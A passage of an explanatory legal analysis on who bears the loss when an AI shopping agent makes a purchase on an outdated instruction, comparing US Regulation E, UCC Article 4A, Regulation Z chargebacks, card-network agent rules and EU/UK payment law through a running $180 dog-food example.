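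The U.S. Code makes a bank liable for the damage it causes by failing to stop a payment after a proper instruction. That could include an overdraft fee as well as the $180. If the bank made an honest mistake despite reasonable precautions, it owes only actual damages.

### When the agent chooses the time and the shop

These rights are much harder to use if the agent decides when and where to buy. Suppose Dana had told it to reorder from the cheapest shop whenever the food ran low, and it bought from one shop on 14 June, a second on 3 July and a third on 20 August. Payments 19 and 48 days apart probably don't recur at substantially regular intervals, so she would have no right under this rule to stop them.

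Even a bank that wanted to help would have trouble applying the procedure, because it has no scheduled date from which to count back three business days and doesn't know which payee to block. If it blocks the first shop, the agent can buy from the second, and Dana may no longer be able to buy a lead from the first shop herself.

It is also unclear whether the original monthly order counts as preauthorised if the agent pays by debit card. Dana approved the payments in advance and does nothing each month, which suggests that it does. The commentary allows for debit cards, since a bank that can't block such a payment itself may have a third party do it. But that procedure is written for a payee that collects under a standing permission, while here the agent starts a new purchase every time. A bank could also argue that Dana acts each month through the agent, because it is her tool. This seems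 strained, because the commentary contrasts automatic payments with those that require the consumer herself to act, such as by entering instructions on a home computer.

Some agents may set up the shop's recurring debit themselves. Regulation E requires a written authorisation that the consumer has signed or similarly authenticated, and the CFPB says that only the consumer can give it, "not, for example, a third-party merchant". Whether an agent's click counts as Dana's own signature is unsettled. If it doesn't, the shop has broken the rule, not her bank.

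The regulation requires one notice that might alert a consumer to an outdated instruction. If a recurring debit will differ from the previous amount, the shop or the bank must notify the consumer at least 10 days beforehand, though she can agree to be notified only of larger changes. A price rise could therefore remind Dana that the order exists, but the rule doesn't require a notice if the price stays at $180, even if her circumstances change.

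If the agent buys at irregular times, Dana's better option is to tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorised to make transfers. This notice ends the exclusion, names the agent rather than a shop, and isn't subject to the three-day requirement. The exclusion ends even if the bank can't distinguish the agent's payments from her own, so the bank has a good reason to cancel the card. If the agent has its own token, the bank may be able to have the network disable only that token.

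### Business accounts

Regulation E protects only consumers. If Dana ran a boarding kennel and its agent paid a supplier by bank transfer from the business account, the transfer would fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on wire transfers and similar payments. Goodwin notes that all 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted Article 4A in nearly identical form.

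Under Minnesota Statutes' *336.4A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, which is typical, a payment order binds the business if the business authorised it or is bound by it under agency law, so apparent authority matters again. Even without any authority, the order can bind the business if the business and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, such as a code that the bank checks. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith. The June 2026 revision of New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* has the same rule.

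An agent that holds the kennel's credentials will pass the bank's security check whether or not it still has permission to act. Article 4A sometimes shifts the loss back to the bank, but this exception is unlikely to help the kennel. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, the exception doesn't apply if the order came from someone the customer had entrusted with its payments, or someone who got the means of access from a source the customer controlled, and the kennel gave the agent its credentials.

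The rules for cancelling an order are also stricter than under Regulation E. Under New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-201 Security Procedure* (2025), a security procedure can cover cancellations as well as payments. Under Minnesota Statutes' *336.4A-211 Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a cancellation has no effect unless it passes the agreed procedure or the bank accepts it anyway. The bank must also receive the cancellation early enough to have a "reasonable opportunity to act" before it accepts the order. If Dana phones to cancel without the right code, her cancellation may have no effect, while the agent's outdated order goes through because the agent has the code.

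If the agent had scheduled the 14 June transfer in advance, a properly verified cancellation on 8 June would normally be early enough to stop it. If the agent instead sends a new order on the 14th, no order exists yet on the 8th, so Dana needs the bank to withdraw the agent's access. A bank that agreed to do this and then accepted the order would struggle to show that it acted in good faith.

Once the bank has accepted an order, Dana generally needs its consent to cancel. After the supplier's bank has also accepted the payment, cancellation is possible only if the order was unauthorised or if it mistakenly duplicated a payment, went to the wrong recipient or was for too large an amount. An order based on an instruction that was correct in March but outdated in June doesn't qualify. The kennel may also owe its bank the cost of an attempted cancellation, including legal fees.

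### Results for the five versions

The table shows whether Dana (or her business) or the bank most likely bears the $180 loss. It doesn't include claims she may have against the shop or the provider.

| Version | Agent pays with a consumer debit card | Shop collects a monthly ACH debit | Agent orders a transfer from a business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: told the agent | Dana, unless she defeats the exclusion | Dana | The business, if the order passed the security procedure |
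| B: told the bank | The bank, most likely | The bank, if it failed to block the debit | The bank, if her notice was valid and early enough |
| C: told the shop | Dana | Uncertain | The business |
| D: told nobody | Dana | Dana | The business |
| E: told nobody, but the agent could read the vet's email | Dana | Dana | The business |

In version A, paying by ACH doesn't help Dana, because the shop had heard nothing and still had her permission to collect.

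The outcome of Version C is uncertain on ACH because the shop itself initiates the debit after Dana has told it to stop, so it has arguably lost its authority to collect. The exclusion may not protect the bank either, since Dana probably gave the shop only her account details. Under the CFPB commentary, a cheque isn't an access device when a merchant copies the account details from it for a single debit, and details typed into a form look similar. Dana would still have to show that she got no benefit from the food. She should also keep a copy of her message. BankersOnline's *Reg E Cancelled Recurring Transactions*, a 2012 answer for bank staff, describes a customer who claimed to have told the merchant but not the bank, and had no proof. In its view, the bank could treat the matter as a "merchant dispute" outside Regulation E.

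With a debit card, version C is worse for her. She hadn't withdrawn the agent's authority when it initiated the payment, so her complaint is against the shop for accepting the order.

FBT Gibbons calls payments like the one in version D "misauthorized", meaning the agent followed its settings but not the consumer's real expectations. Regulation E has no such category, so the payment counts as authorised. In version E, the vet's email may have ended the agent's actual authority, but that doesn't help Dana against the bank if the exclusion applies. She gave the agent her card and never told the bank to stop accepting its payments.

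## Credit cards and chargebacks

If Dana's agent pays by credit card, two sets of rules apply. The Truth in Lending Act, a federal statute that the CFPB implements through Regulation Z, determines whether Dana owes her issuer the $180. The card network's rulebook determines whether the issuer can pass a loss on to the shop. Dana isn't a party to the rulebook, but an issuer that can recover from the shop has less reason to resist her claim.

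### When a charge is unauthorised

Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a charge is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder makes it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder then owes the lesser of $50 and the value of what the unauthorised user obtained before the issuer was notified. Business cards have the same protection, except that an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

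The mention of apparent authority hurts Dana in version A because the shop can probably still rely on the three orders she paid for. If it can, the charge is authorised and the $50 limit doesn't apply. Regulation Z leaves the question of authority to state law.

The issuer must prove that a cardholder is liable, as the D.C. Circuit (2004) noted in *DBI Architects v. American Express*. It must also investigate reasonably before it holds her liable for a charge she reports as unauthorised. The CFPB's suggested steps include comparing the purchase with her earlier ones and checking where the goods went. Those checks work well for detecting thieves, who tend to buy unusual things and send them to other addresses. Dana's June order was for the usual food at the usual price, delivered to her home, so both checks would count against her.

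If the agent had no authority of any kind, Dana might not owe even the $50. The CFPB commentary bars any liability when someone without authority orders online using only the card number and other details printed on the card, because nothing in such an order identifies the user. An issuer could reply that a token tied to one agent does identify the user. This matters little in practice because the card networks already promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised charges, though that promise doesn't cover a charge that counts as authorised.

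Notice works a little differently for credit cards than for bank accounts. Under Regulation Z, a report of possible unauthorised use "need not be initiated by the cardholder", so a warning from the provider to the issuer could count as notice. But if the use was authorised all along, it is disputed whether notice to the issuer changes that.

### Two cases about notice to the issuer

The defendants in the Utah Supreme Court case *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983) were two wives who had tried to cut off their husbands' cards. One of them, Betty Jones, opened two accounts in 1977 and asked the bank to issue cards to her husband too. That November she told the bank in writing that she would no longer pay for his purchases. The bank revoked both accounts and asked for the cards back, but the couple both kept using them. When Jones gave up her cards in March 1978, the balance was $2,685.70.

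Gloria Harlan added her husband to her account in July 1979. After they separated, she asked the bank to close the account or refuse him further credit. She didn't return the cards at that point, and more charges followed, apparently made by her husband.

The court held by three votes to two that both women had to pay. Each husband's card carried his own name and signature, so merchants could reasonably believe he was allowed to use the account. In the majority's view, this apparent authority made the charges authorised, and telling the bank didn't change that, because notice would only remove the $50 liability for a charge that was already unauthorised. The women's contracts therefore governed, and the majority read them as making the women liable until they returned every card.

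Justice Durham, joined by Justice Howe, dissented. She argued that a bank that knows a cardholder has withdrawn permission can't rely on an appearance of permission that misled only the merchants. She also argued that, after notice, the bank was best able to prevent further losses, by closing the account and listing the card in the warning bulletins sent to merchants. She cited a 1980 Federal Trade Commission order forbidding Shell Oil to hold cardholders liable for purchases made after such a notice. She added that an estranged husband is unlikely to hand over his card.

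The other leading case is the Second Circuit's 1991 decision in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc*. PHH leased a corporate jet to Towers and issued it a card for fuel and similar purchases. Towers let the jet's chief pilot, Fred Schley, use the card, at least for flights carrying its own executives. He also charged $89,025.87 in connection with charter flights for other customers, although another company had agreed to pay for the fuel for those flights.

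Towers had to pay the full amount. Schley had apparent authority because the industry customarily entrusted such cards to pilots and the fuel sellers could not tell one kind of flight from the other. The court rejected Towers's argument that this authority ended once PHH learned of the limit, calling it "totally unrealistic" to expect an issuer to pass each cardholder's restrictions on to numerous merchants. A cardholder could instead take back the card or cancel it. A cardholder who tried and failed to recover the card could probably argue that the user had stolen it.

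No judge dissented in *Towers*, but a footnote left open Durham's main point, whether an issuer must show that it, too, reasonably believed the user had authority. The opinion also listed earlier decisions on both sides of the question of notice to the issuer.

Under these two decisions, Dana would probably lose in version B, where she told only the bank that issued her card. But the CFPB commentary supports her in that version. It makes a cardholder liable for a person who exceeds the authority she gave "unless the cardholder has notified the creditor" that this person may no longer use the card. The commentary doesn't help her in version A, because she told the agent and not the bank.

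The practical reasons behind both decisions are also weaker for AI agents. The *Walker* majority thought a cardholder could protect herself by surrendering the cards, but Dana can't physically take back a token stored on a provider's servers. The *Towers* court worried about informing merchants one by one, but today the issuer can decline a payment before the sale goes through, without having to tell the shop why.

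### Goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed

Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute some charges whether or not they were authorized. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, these include charges for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The examples include late delivery, the wrong quantity, the wrong product, and goods she refused because they didn't comply with the contract. Complaints about the quality of goods she has accepted don't qualify.

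The June order was for the right food and arrived on time, so "not delivered as agreed" fits only if Dana can show that there was no agreement to deliver anything, which is easiest in version C. "Not accepted" may fit if she refused the parcel or promptly told the shop she was rejecting it. State law determines whether she accepted the goods, and she almost certainly did if she fed the dog from the bag.

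Goodwin expects some users to describe ordinary regret as a failure of acceptance or delivery, because agents make it easy to buy without thinking. Dana might be tempted to do this in Version D, because her need did change before the purchase. But the shop delivered what the agent ordered with her authority.

To use this right, Dana has to send the issuer a written notice that arrives within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. A phone call isn't enough, although it is enough to report unauthorised use. She doesn't have to approach the shop first. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. If it receives her letter on 10 July and her cycles follow calendar months, the deadline is 30 September. Until then she can withhold the $180, and the issuer can't try to collect it or report it as overdue. If the issuer misses the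 deadline, it generally can't reverse a credit it has given her, even if it later finds evidence against her.

Dana can also use complaints against a merchant as a defence against the card issuer. If the shop had no valid sale, for example, she can refuse to pay the issuer for it. She must first try in good faith to resolve the matter with the shop. The purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, and state law determines where an online purchase took place. The right covers only the amount she still owes for the purchase, so she would lose it by paying the bill first.

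This defence covers disputes with "a person who honors a credit card", which here means the shop. Dana can't use it to hold the issuer responsible for the provider's failure to stop the agent, so it helps her little in version A, where the shop did nothing wrong.

### How a chargeback works

None of these rights determines whether the issuer or the shop finally pays. The networks settle that through chargebacks, on a very large scale. Visa alone processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports. The details vary by network and type of dispute, but a typical case runs as follows:

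1. **Dispute.** Dana tells her issuer that she shouldn't have to pay the $180.
2. **Provisional credit.** The issuer usually takes the amount off her bill while it investigates.
3. **Reason category.** The issuer selects the network's category for the complaint and sends the claim to the shop's bank, which takes the $180 back from the shop and usually adds a fee.
4. **Merchant's evidence.** The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was valid. If the issuer accepts the evidence, it bills Dana again.
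5. **Arbitration.** If the two banks still disagree, one of them can ask the network for a final ruling. The losing side generally pays the network's fees, which can run to hundreds of dollars, so a $180 dispute rarely gets this far.

The category matters because each one has its own requirements. An issuer can lose a reasonable claim by filing it under the wrong heading.

| Complaint | Visa category | Mastercard category | What the claim requires |
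|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud in an online purchase | 10.4, card-absent fraud | 4837, no cardholder authorisation | The cardholder denies authorising the payment or taking part in it |
| Cancelled recurring payment | 13.2 | Part of 4853, cardholder dispute | She withdrew permission before the merchant charged her again |
| Cancelled or returned goods | 13.7 | Part of 4853 | She cancelled the order, or returned the goods or tried to, and didn't get a refund the merchant owed her |

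Visa's merchant guidelines (2024) also list separate conditions for goods that never arrive, goods that are defective or not as described, counterfeits and misrepresentation. None of these covers a correct product that the buyer no longer needs. Neither network has added a category for purchases by agents. TinyFish, a company that builds AI web agents, found none in Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026 and notes in *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* that Visa still handles online purchases that cardholders deny making under its old condition.

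The fraud category for chargebacks fits a stolen card number better than an agent that Dana set up herself. She can truthfully say that she didn't authorise the June payment, but not that she had nothing to do with the agent. An issuer that files the claim as fraud may also be unable to recover the money. Suresh, who works for the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent has authenticated properly and the token is valid.

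The shop's record of past sales can also help it. Since April 2023, Visa has let merchants answer online fraud claims by showing at least two earlier payments that the cardholder didn't dispute and that match the disputed one on details such as the delivery address or device. Those payments generally have to be at least 120 days old. If Dana disputes the June order on 1 July, her first order, on 14 March, is only 109 days old, so the shop can't yet use this remedy. By mid-August it could rely on the March and April orders. A standing order that has run for years would easily meet the requirement, although it is more likely to be out of date.

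**Cancelled recurring payments.** This category is designed for payments that a merchant starts, using card details it has stored with the customer's permission. Visa's *Cancelled Recurring Transaction, Condition 13.2* lists a cardholder who "withdrew permission to charge the account" among its common causes. Dana's agent starts a new purchase each month, so the shop may have no stored permission for her to withdraw.

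The networks treat most card payments as started by either the cardholder or the merchant, and an agent's purchase fits neither description well. FBT Gibbons explains that a later payment started by the merchant needs an identifier linking it to an original transaction in which the customer took part. If the agent chose the shop, there may be no such transaction. The networks assume that a cardholder who starts a payment is present, and Dana was not.

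Dana would be in a better position if the agent had signed her up for the shop's own subscription, because the shop would then start each payment and she could cancel the subscription in the usual way. She would still have to tell the shop. If only the agent received her instruction to stop, she couldn't show that the shop had charged her after a cancellation.

**Cancelled or returned goods.** These claims depend largely on the shop's refund policy and whether the shop disclosed it before the sale. A shop that clearly states that it doesn't take back prescription food has a strong defense against a buyer who simply changed their mind. When an agent makes the purchase, the two sides may disagree about whether the policy was disclosed, because it may have appeared only on a page that the agent read and Dana never saw. Goodwin advises merchants to show the user their terms before the agent completes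 the purchase.

### The networks' 2026 rules for agents

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says the rules require a provider to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of the instruction and the transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that the provider must verify identity to Visa's specifications and pay with the token issued for the purpose.

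FBT Gibbons reports that Mastercard, by contrast, doesn't mention agents in its public processing rules and manages them through products such as Agent Pay. Merchants can accept these payments under their existing card agreements. In a dispute over a Mastercard payment, the banks therefore have to apply rules on stored cards and authentication that were written without agents in mind.

AI agents are already making purchases under these arrangements. In July 2026, Visa announced that agents had made live purchases from independent merchants in Europe (Visa, 2026). More than 30 card issuers took part, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

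The most important term for Dana may be one TinyFish quotes from Visa's rules. It makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", and TinyFish lists acknowledging this responsibility among the requirements. If Dana has accepted such a term, the shop and the issuer will cite it as proof that the June order was hers.

Under Regulation Z, the term can lower a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use but cannot raise it, apart from the exception for larger organisations. If the agent had no authority on 14 June, Dana keeps the $50 limit whatever she acknowledged. She can also argue that she accepted responsibility only for an agent acting on her instructions, and that in version A she had withdrawn them. She cannot argue this in version D, because her instruction was still in force. However, the acknowledgement makes it easier for the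 shop to show that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

Registration hasn't yet moved the loss to providers. Suresh writes that "no liability shift exists yet" and that the networks have no clear answer for agents that misunderstand or exceed their instructions. American Express has promised to protect its cardholders against some agent errors, but that promise doesn't bind other companies. A Visa consulting paper lists liability among the areas that need new models.

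The consumer statutes also don't fully cover the provider. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) quotes the three lawyers' view that most of these duties "still presuppose a direct merchant-consumer relationship at the point of sale". For example, Regulation Z's defence for disputes with merchants doesn't cover the provider.

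### Evidence that an instruction was current

Most of the records these rules call for prove that an instruction was genuine. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the network checks each purchase by an agent against the rules the consumer has set, such as a price limit. The June order would pass this check. Showing that the instruction was also current would take evidence of what happened between 1 March and 14 June.

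| Record | What it would show in version A | What it would show in version D |
|---|---|---|
| The signed mandate of 1 March | Dana gave the instruction | Dana gave the instruction |
| The provider's log of later messages and changes | Dana said "stop" on 8 June | No change |
| A status check at the moment of payment | Withdrawn, if her message had reached the system that was checked | Active |
| Dana's own confirmation shortly before payment | She would probably have refused | She would probably have refused |

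The log of messages is the best evidence in version A. It needs to record when the provider received each message, because a log of only processed changes would miss a change that was received but not processed. In version D, only a recent confirmation from Dana would have revealed the problem, since there is no message to find.

Visa has some of what a status check would need. According to its developer page, providers can set a user's instruction and later update or cancel it through Visa's interface. If Dana's provider had sent her cancellation to Visa on 8 June, Visa could have blocked the payment, or at least kept a timestamp that her issuer could use. In version A, the provider may never have sent it. Visa's record would then still show an active instruction, and an issuer that relied on that record would wrongly conclude that Dana had not cancelled.

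Record-keeping rules may not preserve the relevant evidence either. TinyFish reports that Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, so the confirmation for the June order must be kept until 12 October. It shows what the agent bought but not what Dana had told it six days earlier. TinyFish also found that the public dispute guides have no place for the content of a mandate or a record of how the agent reached its decision.

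The provider holds the log, but in version A it would prove the provider's own mistake, so the provider has a reason not to produce it. The shop doesn't have the log and would rather the issuer never saw it. Dana should therefore save her own copy of the conversation, with the date, before she disputes the charge.

### Following the $180 through a dispute

Suppose the shop pays $5 in card fees on the sale and $20 for any chargeback, and gets neither back. It also spends $130 on the food and shipping. The table shows what each stage costs, leaving out that $130 and counting what Dana owes on her bill as money she has lost.

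| Stage | Dana | Issuer | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the sale | −$180 | $0 | +$175 |
| The issuer gives a provisional credit | $0 | −$180 | +$175 |
| The issuer charges the payment back | $0 | $0 | −$25 |
| The shop's evidence succeeds | −$180 | $0 | +$155 |

If the chargeback stands, the shop is $155 worse off than if it had never made the sale, counting the food and shipping. If the shop wins the dispute with its evidence, it makes $25 on the sale instead of $45.

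**In Version A, Dana told the agent.** If she explains what happened, the issuer will probably conclude that the agent had apparent authority and leave the charge on her bill. She is then out $180 and has to pursue the provider. If the issuer knows less, it may credit her and file a fraud claim. The shop is then out $25 plus the food until it produces its evidence, and Dana owes the money again if the evidence succeeds. If the network's rules for authenticated tokens protect the shop but the issuer lets Dana keep the credit, the issuer loses $180. The provider pays nothing in this process.

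In **Version C**, Dana's message of 8 June clearly asked the shop not to accept further orders from her agent. The issuer can send that message with a claim for cancelled goods, and the shop should end up $155 worse off. The shop might answer that it doesn't take back prescription food, but that wouldn't address Dana's claim that she refused the purchase in advance. The issuer could still lose if the claim doesn't fit the wording of the cancelled-goods category. Dana would still have her defence under Regulation Z if she has not paid and the sale meets the conditions on location. The issuer could then be unable to collect from either Dana or the shop, and would bear the $180 loss itself.

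In **Version D**, Dana told nobody that her instructions were outdated. The agent had authority, the food matched the order, and no dispute category fits, so Dana pays. If she disputes the charge anyway and the shop wins, the shop still loses the $20 chargeback fee.

That fee gives the shop a reason to settle weak complaints. Suppose Dana complains to the shop first. A full refund would leave it $5 down, not counting the cost of the food. If it refuses and she disputes the charge, it might spend $40 of staff time preparing its evidence. It would be $115 up if it wins and $65 down if it loses. On these figures, refusing is worthwhile only if the shop has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. Users who complain may therefore get refunds the rules don't entitle them to, while those who never check their statements pay in full.

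Repeated disputes cost merchants more than the individual fees. Goodwin warns that merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties or losing their card processing. SeamlessChex, which sells payment services, reports in *Visa Chargeback Rules* that Visa lowered its threshold for excessive disputes in the US, Canada and the EU from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026. Merchants above the threshold can be charged $8 for each fraudulent or disputed transaction.

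### The merchant's objection

Merchants object that a chargeback makes them pay for a mistake they had no way to see. In version A, the message that should have prevented the sale was in the provider's system. The shop loses the food and the sale price, and it has to pay a fee to contest the chargeback. A large retailer may be able to recover these losses from the provider by contract, but Goodwin doubts that small merchants have the bargaining power to do this.

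The usual reply is that merchants accept this risk in return for the extra sales that cards bring, and can spread the cost over all their customers. They can also limit the risk somewhat by asking for proof that an instruction is still active and by offering returns on orders placed by agents. Visa has made disputes somewhat easier for merchants to handle. Since April 2026, they have been able to share their records of earlier matching payments with banks through a tool designed to prevent unnecessary disputes.

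This reply is convincing in version C, where the shop had Dana's message and took the order anyway. It is much less convincing in version A, where even a shop that checked the mandate would have found it active if the provider had never recorded her "stop". Spreading a loss over customers also doesn't explain why the shop's customers should bear it rather than the provider's. In *Walker*, Durham quoted the argument that issuers should bear fraud losses because they choose the merchants and design the security systems. That argument doesn't support charging the shop either, and for agent payments, part of the security system now belongs to the provider.

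AI agent providers now have to register with Visa, so Visa could require them to keep records of the instructions they receive. It could also require a provider to reimburse the shop when those records show that the provider received a cancellation and its agent bought anyway.

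## Withdrawing consent under EU and UK payment law

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Member states had to write the 2015 directive into national law by January 2018. The directive covers card payments, bank transfers and direct debits, in which a business collects money from a customer's account. The UK put the same rules into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU.

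| Subject | EU Directive | UK Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Giving and withdrawing consent | Article 64 | Regulation 67 |
| Proof that a payment was authorised | Article 72 | Regulation 75 |
| Refund of unauthorised payments | Article 73 | Regulation 76 |
| The payer's share of the loss | Article 74 (up to €50) | Regulation 77 (up to £35) |
| Refund of some authorised payments | Articles 76 and 77 | Regulations 79 and 80 |
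| Last moment to recall an order | Article 80 | Regulation 83 |
| Strong customer authentication | Article 97 | Regulation 100 |

Suppose that Dana lives in Ireland, her agent pays with her debit card, and the food costs €180 with a limit of €200.

### Withdrawing consent to a series

Article 64 lets a payer withdraw her consent to a series of payments, and any later payment then counts as unauthorised. Unlike the US right to stop preauthorised transfers, this right doesn't require the payments to recur at regular intervals. It could therefore help a user whose agent buys from whichever shop is cheapest when the food runs low. One permission, given on 1 March, covers all these purchases, so the user can argue that they form a series, though a bank might object that they are separate payments.

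A payer can also recall a single order, up to a deadline. Article 80, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, sets the deadline by type of payment:

| Payment | Last moment to recall it |
|---|---|
| Order sent straight to the bank | Before the bank receives it |
| Payment started by or through the shop, or through a payment initiation service | Before the payer gives the shop or the service her consent |
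| Direct debit | End of the business day before the agreed debit date |
| Transfer scheduled for a later date | End of the business day before that date |

After that, Dana needs her bank's agreement. For direct debits and payments that go through the shop or a payment initiation service, she also needs the shop's agreement.

A card payment goes through the shop, so it falls under the second row, and a bank could argue that Dana consented on 1 March and has been unable to recall anything since. But Article 64 expressly allows users to withdraw from a series, and the bank's reading would leave card users with no way to do so. It makes more sense to apply the deadline to each order separately. The June order didn't exist on 8 June, so Dana was in time.

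### Who has to hear the withdrawal

Under the Directive, the payer and her bank agree on the form of consent and the procedure for giving it. She can also consent through the shop or through a payment initiation service, a firm licensed to start transfers from accounts at other banks. But Article 64 doesn't specify who must receive her withdrawal of consent.

In version B, Dana told her bank, so the payment on 14 June was unauthorised and the bank has to refund it. Under agency law, the agent may still have had authority because it hadn't heard from her. That shouldn't matter, because authorisation under Article 64 depends on the payer's consent, and she had withdrawn hers by telling the bank before it paid. She should still follow any withdrawal procedure in the bank's terms, so that nobody can dispute what she meant.

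Version A is harder. The bank can argue that on 14 June it received a payment in the form Dana had agreed to, and that a message to another company doesn't change that. Dana can answer that only the payer can consent, and that she no longer did. Article 80 ties some of its deadlines to what the bank has received, but Article 64 sets no such condition for withdrawing consent to a series of payments. The Directive also has no equivalent of the US exclusion for people to whom a consumer has given her card.

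Dana has the better argument on the wording, but she could still lose, because a national court might fill the gap with its country's agency law and let the bank rely on the agent's apparent authority. Her position is strongest if she gave the bank her consent through the provider, because it is then reasonable for her to withdraw it through the provider too. The same reasoning would help her in version C if the shop collects the payments itself.

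### Who refunds an unauthorised payment

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. It can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. Dana must tell the bank without undue delay once she knows about the payment, and in any case within 13 months of the debit.

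This deadline matters when nobody notices the charges. On 1 October, Dana reports the four unwanted orders from June to September. If they are unauthorised, she can recover all €720, whereas in the US she would bear the loss from at least the September order.

The burden of proof also favours her. If she denies that she authorised a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, correctly recorded and unaffected by a fault in the bank's service. A record that someone used her card or token isn't necessarily enough to show that she authorised the payment. A valid token and a mandate signed in March may therefore not defeat her claim, particularly if she kept a dated copy of her "stop".

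Even if Dana's bank refunds her, the shop can still ask her for the price if the sale binds her. EU and UK consumer law may help her, because it generally lets people who buy goods online return them within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. A sealed bag of dog food would normally qualify, even though the shop refused to take it back.

Some agents may pay by starting a transfer from the user's bank account. The law firm Ashurst asks whether the company behind such an agent needs a licence as a payment initiation service. If Dana's provider is a payment initiation service, her bank still refunds her first, but the provider must immediately compensate the bank if the provider was responsible. The provider would also have to prove that no fault in its part of the service affected the payment. That would be difficult in version A, where the provider received her message and its software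 made the purchase anyway.

This is a more direct route to the provider than a chargeback, which only moves the loss to the shop. It may not work against a provider that only enters card details at a checkout. Article 92 also requires an "intermediary" to compensate the bank for an unauthorised payment attributable to it, but it is unclear whether that covers the provider of an AI agent.

### When the payer bears the loss

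Dana may have to bear up to €50 of an unauthorised payment made with a lost, stolen or misappropriated card. A bank might call the agent's continued use of her token misappropriation. Even then, she owes nothing if she couldn't have detected the misappropriation before the payment, and a user who has told her agent to stop has little reason to suspect that it still holds a working token.

She bears the whole loss if it results from her own fraud, or from a deliberate or grossly negligent failure to meet her duties as a card user. Those duties are to follow the card's terms, take reasonable steps to keep her security details safe, and promptly report loss, theft or unauthorised use. They don't include reviewing old instructions. Forgetting about a dog-food order for three months isn't gross negligence, although noticing unauthorised payments and ignoring them for months might be.

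The bank's best argument would be that the cardholder broke the card's terms by giving her details to software. This is plausible if she typed her banking password into an unknown app, but much weaker if the bank itself issues tokens for AI agents, because it has then invited her to use the card this way.

### Refunds of payments the user did authorise

Versions D and E usually fail under rules on unauthorised payments, because Dana never withdrew her consent. The Directive does let her recover some authorised payments that a business started, or that went through it, if two conditions hold:

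1. She didn't agree to an exact amount when she authorised the payment.
2. The amount was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract with the bank and the circumstances.

She has eight weeks from the debit to request a refund, so her deadline for the June order is 9 August. The bank then has 10 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal.

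Dana probably meets the first condition, since she set only a limit of €200. She fails the second because she had paid €180 three times before. The test concerns the amount, so it would help her if the price had doubled, but it doesn't cover a payment of the usual size for something she no longer needs.

The rule for direct debits in euros is much more generous. Dana can demand a refund within eight weeks without meeting either condition, and her bank can't refuse. If the shop collects the €180 by direct debit, she can get her money back even in version D, where she told nobody and everyone did what she had asked. The shop may still have a valid claim for the price, but it has to pursue her for the money.

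This unconditional right doesn't extend to direct debits in pounds. UK customers rely instead on the industry's Direct Debit Guarantee, which promises a refund of payments taken in error. It isn't clear that this covers a debit of the expected amount on the expected day.

### A check at the moment of payment

Strong customer authentication means confirming the payer's identity with at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. UK and EU payment firms must apply it when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). The payer must also see the amount and who will receive it, as David Tilbury explains in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*.

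The check is meant to prevent fraud, but it could also catch outdated instructions. If Dana's phone had asked for her fingerprint on 14 June and shown her the shop's name and the amount, €180, she could have refused. This would work in all five versions, including the two in which she had told nobody.

However, several exemptions let a payment go through without the check. The main ones under the EU's technical standards are:

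- **Trusted beneficiaries:** the payer has put the shop on a list of approved payees.
- **Recurring payments:** the payment belongs to a series of equal amounts to the same payee, and the payer authenticated the first.
- **Small payments:** an online payment is for €30 or less, up to a cumulative limit.
- **Low risk:** the payment firm's analysis finds little risk of fraud, and its fraud rate is low enough for a payment of that size.

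Payments that a shop starts itself, using an earlier permission, are also generally outside the requirement.

Dana's order could easily qualify for an exemption. It goes to a familiar shop for the same amount each month, which suggests a low risk of fraud but is little evidence that her dog still eats the food. Tilbury describes two other ways to make later payments without asking the user to authenticate again. A payment firm can store the result of her first authentication as a token for the agent, or she can authenticate once when she signs up and authorise the agent to act from then on. With either method, the fingerprint she gave in March would also cover a payment in June.

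If the payer's bank doesn't require strong authentication, she bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment, even if she was grossly negligent, unless she acted fraudulently. If the shop or the shop's bank failed to accept the authentication, it has to compensate her bank. These rules give payment firms a reason to ask Dana in version A if her message to the agent ended her consent, but not in version D, where the payment is authorised and the bank loses nothing by not asking her.

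### How the results differ from US law

| Issue | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, debit card | Unsettled, though Dana has the better argument against the bank | Dana, unless she defeats the exclusion |
| Version B, debit card | The bank | The bank, most likely |
| Version D, monthly debit from her account | In euros, the shop, if Dana asks for a refund within eight weeks and it doesn't pursue her | Dana |
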